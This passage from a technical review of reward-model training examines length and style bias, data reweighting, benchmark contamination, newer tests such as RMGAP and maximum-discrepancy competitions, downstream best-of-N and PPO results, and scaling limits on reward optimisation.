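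In the last step of the Llama series, from 3 to 8 billion parameters, hard accuracy rose by 18.7 points, or 13.2 per doubling. The previous Llama step added only 6.3 points per doubling, and the last Qwen3 step added 2.2. Most of the jump has little to do with style, since accuracy on pairs with matching styles rose from 84.1% to 95.0%, while *s* fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. As with the average scores, the change of base model or the curation process may have contributed. Overlap between the training pairs and RM-Bench could also produce this pattern, because familiar questions would raise accuracy regardless of style.

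Training Llama-3.1-8B on the curated pairs instead of the older ones raised its Hard accuracy from 46.6% to 86.5%. No increase in model size on fixed data raises accuracy nearly as much. But the two sets of pairs differ in both the quality and the number of their labels.

### How a reliance on length forms and fades

Reward models can learn to favor longer answers even when the labels aren't badly wrong. In the open preference datasets that Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite, the longer answer is preferred 56 to 63% of the time, so length is a weak predictor of preference that is easy to learn.

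In WorldPM, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba split held-out forum pairs into those where the longer answer had won and those where the shorter one had, then tracked the reward model's accuracy on each group during training. Very early on, the model was right on 82% of the pairs with a longer winner but only 57% of those with a shorter winner. Accuracy on the longer-winner pairs then stayed roughly level, while accuracy on the shorter-winner pairs kept rising by about the same amount with each doubling of the training data.

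The Bradley-Terry loss helps explain the difference. Once a model favours longer answers, it gives most longer winners a high probability, so those pairs cause only small updates. Pairs with a shorter winner still have a high loss and cause large updates. To reduce that loss without getting the other pairs wrong, the model has to learn features that identify the better answer whatever its length. More data gives it more chances to learn them, but each extra pair helps less than the last.

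To measure the reliance on style, the WorldPM team used the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Here one variable records whether the first answer in a pair is longer, and the other whether the model prefers the first answer:

φ = (*n*₁₁*n*₀₀ − *n*₁₀*n*₀₁) / √(*n*₁. *n*₀. *n*.₁ *n*.₀)

*n*₁₁ is the number of pairs where both variables are "yes", *n*₀₀ is the number where both are "no", and *n*₁₀ and *n*₀₁ are the numbers where they differ. The dotted terms are the totals for each value of each variable. If the longer answer comes first in half the pairs and the model picks it equally often in either position, the formula reduces to φ = 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the longer answer. A model that ignores length has a φ of 0, and one that always picks the longer answer has a φ of 1.

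If the longer answer wins 60% of the pairs, the labels have a φ of 0.20. With the early accuracies of 82% on pairs where the longer answer wins and 57% on pairs where the shorter one wins, the model scores the longer answer higher in 0.6 × 82% + 0.4 × 43% = 66% of pairs. Its φ is about 0.33, so it favors longer answers more strongly than the labels do. If accuracy on pairs with a shorter winner rises to 70%, φ falls to about 0.22.

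The team also found that the models' predictions correlated more strongly with length than the human labels did, and that this gap tended to shrink with more data and larger models. Both the labels and the predictions correlated less with Markdown formatting than with length.

These measurements come from StackExchange pairs like those used in training, but the effect seems to carry over to chatbot answers. In the team's best-of-N experiment, the answers the reward models chose got shorter on average as training went on, and the 72-billion-parameter model chose shorter answers than the 7-billion-parameter one. This fits the steady fall in WorldPM's loss on adversarial tests.

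### Changing the weight of each pair

If pairs in which the shorter response was preferred teach a reward model to ignore length, a developer could give those pairs more weight instead of collecting millions more pairs. Wang, Donoway and Murfet did something similar with a method called patterning, which estimates how each training pair affects the length bias.

They started with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on the older Skywork pairs. They then added noise to its parameters during further small training steps, while keeping them close to their original values, and saved 400 slightly different versions. For each version, they measured the loss on every training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. If versions with a lower loss on a particular pair also tend to have a lower loss on Hard, then giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. They call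 this effect the pair's susceptibility:

χ = −Cov(*B*, ℓ − *L*)

Here *B* is the loss on one group of benchmark comparisons, ℓ is the loss on the training pair, and *L* is the average training loss. A negative χ means that giving the pair more weight should lower *B*.

Next, they set a target that raised the loss on Easy and lowered it on Normal and Hard, and calculated the smallest set of changes to the pairs' weights that should produce it. They then retrained the model from the start with the new weights, swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the roughly 5% of pairs whose weight was negative. The changes were too large for the underlying approximation to be reliable, so they used the theory as a guide to the direction of the change and chose its strength by experiment.

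The table gives accuracy before and after reweighting, averaged over five runs.

| RM-Bench domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 to 65.5 | 73.2 to 74.3 | 29.9 to 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 to 73.2 | 52.2 to 52.9 | 29.1 to 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 to 77.3 | 60.6 to 58.4 | 21.4 to 35.2 |
| Safety, harmful requests | 99.1 to 92.8 | 98.6 to 99.4 | 96.9 to 99.8 |
| Safety, harmless requests | 96.3 to 52.2 | 92.2 to 75.4 | 74.9 to 89.1 |
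| Overall | 87.6 to 73.6 | 70.6 to 69.1 | 42.4 to 56.6 |

Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, but Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, so the RM-Bench average hardly changed. RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 1.4 points. In chat, Easy and Hard accuracy ended up almost equal, as they should when style no longer affects the model's scores.

Results on code didn't improve. The new weights mostly penalize length, and among pairs of similar length they have almost no correlation with formatting. Code may have less length bias to remove, since a concise correct answer averages 503 tokens and an elaborate wrong one 658, compared with 40 and 489 in chat. The model also scores close to chance on code pairs with matching styles, so it has little besides style to help it identify the correct answer.

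The correction caused a sharp fall on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The right answer to these requests is a full reply and the wrong one is usually a short refusal, so a penalty on length favours the refusal. The researchers found 2,112 such training pairs in which the chosen answer was at least twice as long as the rejected refusal. The method had cut their average weight to 0.27 and reversed the labels of more than a quarter of them. When the researchers reset these weights to 1, the fall on the Easy comparisons shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the overall gain on Hard grew slightly.

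A target with separate goals for each domain also avoided most of the damage. It raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points and the RM-Bench average by 1.7, but lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 4.3. Weights based on length alone did much worse. They overcorrected so much that the model scored higher on Hard than on Easy.

### Targeted data against more data

Without recalculation, the weights raised Hard accuracy on other Gemma 2 models by 16.0 points at 2 billion parameters and by 13.6 at 27 billion. The reweighted 2-billion-parameter model scored 57.6%, 13 points above the ordinary 27-billion-parameter one. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, so the best weights seem to depend partly on the base model.

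Reweighting the data reduced the effect of style far more than adding parameters did, and it required no new pairs. But it didn't make the model better at recognising correct answers. For the 9-billion-parameter model, reweighting cut *s* from 0.67 to 0.23 and left *m* slightly lower, at 0.50. Skywork's experimental Llama model also has an *s* of 0.23, but its *m* is 1.87, which is why it scores 93.5% on Hard while the reweighted model scores 56.6%. A developer can reduce a known bias by reweighting a small dataset, but improving a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones requires a better base model or more and better labels.

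The evidence for reweighting is also narrower than the gain on Hard suggests. The target and the main test both came from RM-Bench, and the team consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so neither benchmark is an independent check. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, before any retraining. The method could still be useful on a larger dataset, where it might remove the style bias that remains after curation.

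## Do the gains hold on fresh tests and when the model is used for training?

Most of the evidence so far comes from seven public tests. High scores on them may reflect good judgement, test questions in the training data, or developers keeping whatever raised those scores. Newer tests help separate these explanations, and so do experiments that use a reward model to pick an assistant's answers or to train the assistant.

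### Test prompts in the training data

The first Skywork dataset did contain test questions. While its developers were writing *Skywork-Reward*, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 prompts in one part of the dataset, Magpie Ultra, might overlap with RewardBench. Llama 3.1 405B had generated these prompts using the Magpie method, in which a language model is given only the opening of a conversation and generates the user's message. The RewardBench team suspects that the test prompts were in Llama's training data and that the model reproduced them.

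The developers deleted the matching Magpie Ultra pairs, which left about 77,000 pairs, and retrained both models. Scores on the test that overlapped with the deleted pairs rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues found that the cleaned versions scored 1.4 and 0.5 points lower. Memorisation would produce the opposite pattern, but the changes are small, and retraining alone could account for much of them.

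The leak may have had little effect because it exposed only RewardBench's prompts. Llama wrote Magpie's answers and another reward model, ArmoRM, ranked them, so training on the leaked prompts didn't reveal which RewardBench answers were preferred. The developers suspect that many of the deleted pairs reflected preferences that differ from RewardBench's. A leak that included the test's own answers and labels would be more damaging.

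The cleaning was also less thorough than you might expect from the number of deleted pairs. In the table, a training prompt matches a test prompt if they share at least seven consecutive words.

| Training set | Matching training prompts | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow's mixture of about 700,000 pairs | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork's 80,000 pairs, first version | 5,402 | 673 |
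| The same, after cleaning | 445 | 460 |

Cleaning removed 92% of the training prompts that matched test prompts, but the number of affected test prompts fell by only 32%. The scores hardly changed when the developers deleted every remaining match and retrained, so they consider the leftover overlap probably harmless.

For the second generation, the Skywork team deleted pairs that shared a run of 13 words with a test prompt. Requiring a longer run means fewer pairs are flagged by mistake for sharing stock phrases such as "write a Python function that takes a list", but short prompts escape the filter. "Name a color of the rainbow", from RewardBench 2, has six words, so both a 7-word and a 13-word filter would miss an exact copy. Word matching also misses paraphrases and translations, and a filter applied only to prompts misses a test answer attached to a new question.

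Developers can fit their models to a test even without a leak. After releasing the first Skywork models, the team filtered the data again with several language models and added 20,000 pairs it had earlier discarded. The 27-billion-parameter model then reached 96.8 on RewardBench. The team didn't release that version, partly because it couldn't tell whether the score reflected overfitting or better judgement. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own. They take this as a possible sign that other developers had tuned their models to the original test.

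### Leakage through the base model

A reward model can also inherit test questions from its base model, and filtering the preference pairs won't remove them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for such leaks in four public base models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a benchmark question, then let it keep writing after its answer. If it then reproduced another test question word for word, along with the reference answer, they counted that second question as leaked.

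ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval, 80.1% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and 34.6% of the science questions in GPQA-Main. On HumanEval, MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1% and Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%. Marking every leaked question wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models.

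The strict matching rule probably misses many leaks. ERNIE's rate was only 6.1% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough checks, presumably because the reference programs are written differently. So a rate of zero doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on a test.

The concern for reward models is indirect, because none of the 20 benchmarks is a reward-model test and none of the reward models in the main comparisons was built on these four base models. The code prompts in RewardBench and RM-Bench come from an extension of HumanEval, so a reward model whose base had memorised the reference programs might recognise a correct answer without understanding the code. In a comparison of reward models, the resulting higher accuracy would look like the benefit of a better or larger base.

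### A test of preferences stated in the prompt

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can follow a preference that the prompt expresses. For each of its 1,097 items, language models wrote four answers to the same question in styles that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a prompt for each answer, describing a situation in which that answer fits best. In an item about the meaning of armed robbery, a prompt from someone preparing legal documents calls for a terse, formal definition, while one about a safety workshop for teenagers calls for a long, chatty explanation. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which makes 12 prompts per item.

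In this design, a reward model can't beat chance by preferring the same kind of answer regardless of the prompt. Each answer in a pair is right for its own prompts and wrong for the other's, so a model that always preferred the longer answer, or always the shorter, would get exactly half of the comparisons right.

| Model | RMGAP, pairs | RMGAP, best of four | Average on the seven older tests |
|---|---|---|---|
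| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 49.2 | 79.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0 | 46.6 | 85.8 |
| Skywork's first generation, Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7 | 42.1 | 70.1 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 61.9 | 38.2 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank the answers | 69.8 | 49.3 | Not listed |

On the same Llama base, Skywork's second generation beats its first by 3.3 points on RMGAP pairs, compared with 15.7 points on the seven older tests. The gain is smaller on RMGAP partly because scores there are closer together. They span 8.1 points from InternLM2-7B-Reward to the best reward model in the table, compared with 20.6 on the older tests. But the gain is also a smaller share of that span, about 40% on RMGAP compared with 76% on the older tests. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, from a team that used Skywork's earlier data, scored 67.3 on RMGAP, less than a point below the model trained on 26 million curated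 pairs.

This doesn't necessarily mean the older scores were inflated. Skywork's annotators put correctness ahead of presentation, but Zhou and Li checked that the answers in RMGAP's mathematics and coding items were correct, so that only style should decide between them. A reward model that had become much better at spotting errors would gain little on those items. The result suggests that the benefit of curation depends heavily on whether answers in the new domain are judged by the criteria the annotators used.

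The Llama V2 model led on all seven older tests but trails the Qwen3 V2 model by about 2 points in each of RMGAP's four domains (chat, writing, reasoning and safety). Both models learned from the same preference pairs, so the data alone can't explain the reversal. Some of the Llama model's lead may be specific to the older tests, perhaps because they overlap with the training data or because the curation process suited that base model.

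Zhou and Li also prompted Qwen3-235B, a general language model with about 29 times as many parameters as the best reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. When the general model ranked all four answers at once, it was practically as accurate as the reward model, but its rankings were much less stable. It put the answers in the same order for all three paraphrases only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the reward model.

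That result is better evidence about the effect of prompting than about the effect of size. With the same ranking method, the general-purpose Qwen3-8B scored 57.8% on pairs and Qwen3-235B scored 69.8%, a gain of about 2.4 points per doubling of model size. But Qwen3-8B reached 67.1% when the researchers asked it whether each answer was good and used the probability of a "yes" as the score. They didn't try that method on the larger model. RMGAP also includes no trained reward model above 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether a larger one would do better.

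All the prompts and answers are machine-written. Two language models checked them, a third settled disagreements, and people inspected a random 20% of the items. There is no measured score for human readers, so nobody knows how far 70% is from the best achievable result.

### A test built from disagreements

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search for the pairs on which two reward models disagree most and ask a judge which model is right, rather than fixing a set of test pairs in advance.

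They drew 1,000 prompts from a pool based on six existing benchmarks, whose questions they had rewritten to reduce contamination. Five language models answered each prompt, and ten reward models scored the answers. Because raw scores from different reward models aren't comparable, the researchers rescaled them:

*s*′ = (*s* − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The lowest and highest scores are the extremes that the reward model gave to any answer in the collection. For two reward models A and B and two answers to the same prompt, the disagreement is

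|(*s*′_A1 − *s*′_A2) − (*s*′_B1 − *s*′_B2)|

where the numbers refer to the answers. If A gives the answers 0.8 and 0.3 and B gives them 0.4 and 0.7, the gaps are 0.5 and −0.3, and the disagreement is 0.8. For every two reward models, the researchers kept the ten pairs of answers with the largest disagreement. Ten reward models form 45 match-ups, so there were 450 pairs in total. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better answer in each, and a reward model won if it agreed with Claude and its opponent didn't. A Bradley-Terry model turned the wins into a ranking.

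| Rank | Reward model | Agreement with the judge on disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skywork's first generation, Gemma-2-27B | 91.6% |
| 2 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% |
| 3 | Reward-Model-Mistral-7B | 65.3% |
| 4 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 49.9% |
| 5 | ArmoRM, 8B | 48.3% |
| 6 | Skywork's first generation, Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1% |
| 7 | Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 37.6% |
| 8 | OpenAssistant's DeBERTa | 36.7% |
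| 9 | Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.2-3B | 26.0% |
| 10 | Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% |

The model with the best average on the seven older tests comes last, and Skywork's older, larger model comes first. Taken at face value, this ranking would mean that training on 26 million curated pairs made reward models worse on unfamiliar material, and that a 2023 DeBERTa model with less than half a billion parameters is more accurate than two of the V2 models.

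When two reward models prefer different answers, one must be right and the other wrong, so the average agreement across all ten models is about 50% however good they are. A model that scores 24.9% was wrong in most of these disagreements, but it may still usually prefer the better answer. The disagreements are also very rare cases. With ten possible answer pairs per prompt, each comparison between two models used 10 of 10,000 pairs, or 0.1%. A reward model with a few extreme errors could therefore rank last even if it was the most accurate on all the other pairs.

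The study used few pairs and a single judge, Claude, but neither seems to have affected the results much. When Luo and colleagues repeated the whole procedure five times with new prompts and answers, most models kept the same rank or moved by one. The ranking from five pairs per match-up was also very close to the ranking from 100. On a sample of 200 pairs, two other language models agreed with Claude 95% and 96% of the time, and the majority view of three language-processing researchers matched Claude's 94.5% of the time. People and GPT-4 agreed only about 75% of the time on RMB, so most of the disputed pairs in this study seem to have a clear winner, and the V2 models' losses are probably real errors.

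The rescaling is a more serious problem, because each model's highest and lowest scores set its scale. Suppose a reward model scores most answers between −10 and 10 but gives one garbled answer −80. Its range is then 90, so a gap of 9 points becomes 0.10. For a second model with the same ordinary scores and no outlier, the range is 20 and the same gap becomes 0.45. The largest disagreements would then mostly be pairs where the second model has a strong preference and the first a weak one. Since strong preferences tend to be more reliable, the second model would be right more often on these pairs even if the two were equally accurate overall. The robustness checks all use the same rescaling, so they can't detect this effect. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation instead would be a simple test.

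The examples in the paper suggest that curation may also have contributed to the V2 models' losses, by weakening their preference for long answers too much on some open questions. Their Hard scores on RM-Bench show how much less they favour length after curation. Luo and colleagues found that some reward models preferred short answers where a fuller explanation was better. In one case, two answers explain what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff, and both correctly reject the story of mass suicide. A Skywork model preferred the shorter list of facts, while Claude preferred the longer account of how a Disney film spread the myth.

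The study is weak evidence about the effect of model size. The two 27-billion-parameter models ranked highest, but a 7-billion-parameter model came third. Skywork's first-generation models, which were trained on the same 80,000 pairs, agreed with the judge 91.6% of the time at 27 billion parameters and 44.1% at 8 billion, but they have different base models. As on RMGAP, the V2 model built on Qwen3-8B finished ahead of the one built on Llama-3.1-8B, which adds to the doubt about the Llama model's large lead on the older tests.

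Luo and colleagues also used 4,500 disputed pairs to train a reward model based on ArmoRM. They report that its average score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8 to 59.9, but the six domain scores they give for the retrained model average 58.0, which would make the gain 1.2 points. Ties improved by 7.1 points and mathematics by 4.5, while Focus fell by 5.4. Both versions scored well below the published ArmoRM, which Malik and colleagues list at 66.5.

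### Does a better score make a better assistant?

Liu and colleagues also checked the Skywork reward model on a private set of human-labelled pairs after each round of curation, but used the scores only for reference. The set is a useful safeguard because it is private and so can't have leaked into public data. But if the same annotators labelled it under the same guidelines, agreement with it mainly shows that the model learned the team's standard.

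Liu and colleagues also claim strong results for the V2 models in best-of-N selection and other downstream uses. Malik and colleagues, who are outside the Skywork team, provide broader evidence by comparing many reward models in two kinds of use.

In the best-of-N test, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, instruction following and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The average quality of the selected answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores, so differences in score account for about three quarters of the variation in results. Of the six domains, Factuality predicted the results best, and it is also one of the domains that gained most from size in the Qwen3 series. Because the 113 models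 range from poor to excellent, the correlation could be weaker among the best ones alone.

The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu 3 assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF method. Before this training, the assistant averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The worst reward models produced clearly worse assistants, but reward models with accuracy scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced assistants of similar quality. These assistants averaged about the same as a version trained directly on the preference pairs, which scored 60.3.

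Some reward models with high scores did badly when used for training. The assistant improved much less when the reward model had a different starting point than the assistant, such as Meta's Instruct version of Llama 3.1 instead of Tulu 3, even though both are built on the same pretrained model. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained only on Skywork's data while the PPO prompts came from Tulu's. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, not simply download the model.

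A likely reason for the contrast is that PPO keeps changing what the assistant writes, while best-of-N selection leaves the assistant unchanged. Malik and colleagues cite research showing that PPO results also depend on how much a reward model's scores vary between an assistant's answers to the same prompt, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure.

The 17 reward models in the PPO experiment had to split text into word fragments the same way as the assistant, which excluded the Qwen3 models. The experiment also covered only one assistant. In Dou and colleagues' POLAR experiments, the benefit of a larger reward model depended on the assistant, so the plateau may occur at a different point for other assistants.

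### How far can more comparisons take an assistant?

Gao and colleagues showed that as answers are optimised harder against an imperfect reward model, their true quality first rises and then levels off or falls. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how high that peak can be when the reward model has learned from *M* preference comparisons.

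The theory treats the true quality of an answer as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It limits the average gain over the original assistant to

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

*K* measures how far optimisation moves the assistant from its original behaviour. For best-of-N selection, *K* is usually calculated as log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is about 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and 8.0 for the best of 8,192. *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a prompt, and is used as a proxy for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another.

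The square root of a logarithm comes from the shape of the bell curve. Very good answers are so rare that the best of *n* random draws lies, on average, no more than √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the mean. That limit is 3.0 for 100 draws and only 4.3 for 10,000. Since *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, the data can't identify anything much better than the best of 2*M* draws. The smaller of *K* and the logarithm limits the gain, so neither harder optimisation nor more comparisons will help when the other is the limiting factor.

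The formula also gives an estimate for a less familiar domain, where *p* is low. If only one comparison in a hundred is relevant, 300,000 comparisons count as 3,000. This hundredfold cut in useful data lowers the ceiling set by the data from 5.2σ to 4.2σ, a drop of only about a fifth.

To test the shape of the curve, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia as the source of true preferences. It labelled pairs of answers written by a 4-billion-parameter assistant, and Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. Each reward model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to 128 new prompts. For each amount of data, the researchers recorded the highest gain in true score at any *N* and fitted

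peak gain = *a* + *b* √(log *M*)

At 0.6 billion parameters, the square root of the logarithm fitted with an *R*² of 0.992. A curve proportional to √*M* reached only 0.803 and a straight line 0.571, so returns clearly diminish. The evidence for the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm is much weaker. The plain logarithm scored 0.990 at this size and fitted slightly better than the square root when the labels contained random errors. For the two larger models with error-free labels, the square root fitted significantly better.

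The choice between the two curves matters for anyone planning a larger dataset. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons is a 500-fold increase. If the plain logarithm is right, another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would bring the same gain again. If the square-root version is right, the same gain would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. Both figures are far outside the tested range, and each curve is fitted to only ten points.

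Each prompt supplied 300 pairs, so the number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, from 2 prompts to 1,000. The curve therefore shows the combined benefit of more pairs and more varied questions. The test questions were new, but they came from Chatbot Arena, as the training prompts did, so they didn't test a new domain. The formula has no term for reward-model size. Size could still change *a* and *b*, but the theory doesn't predict how.

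The clean labels may also make the results too optimistic. The Nvidia model both labelled the training pairs and scored the final answers, so the labels had no consistent bias relative to the test. The gains followed nearly the same kind of curve even when a third of the labels were randomly wrong. In Skywork's experiments, however, adding another 12 million public preference pairs with their original labels brought no improvement. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their law with human preferences or with an assistant that learns from the reward model.
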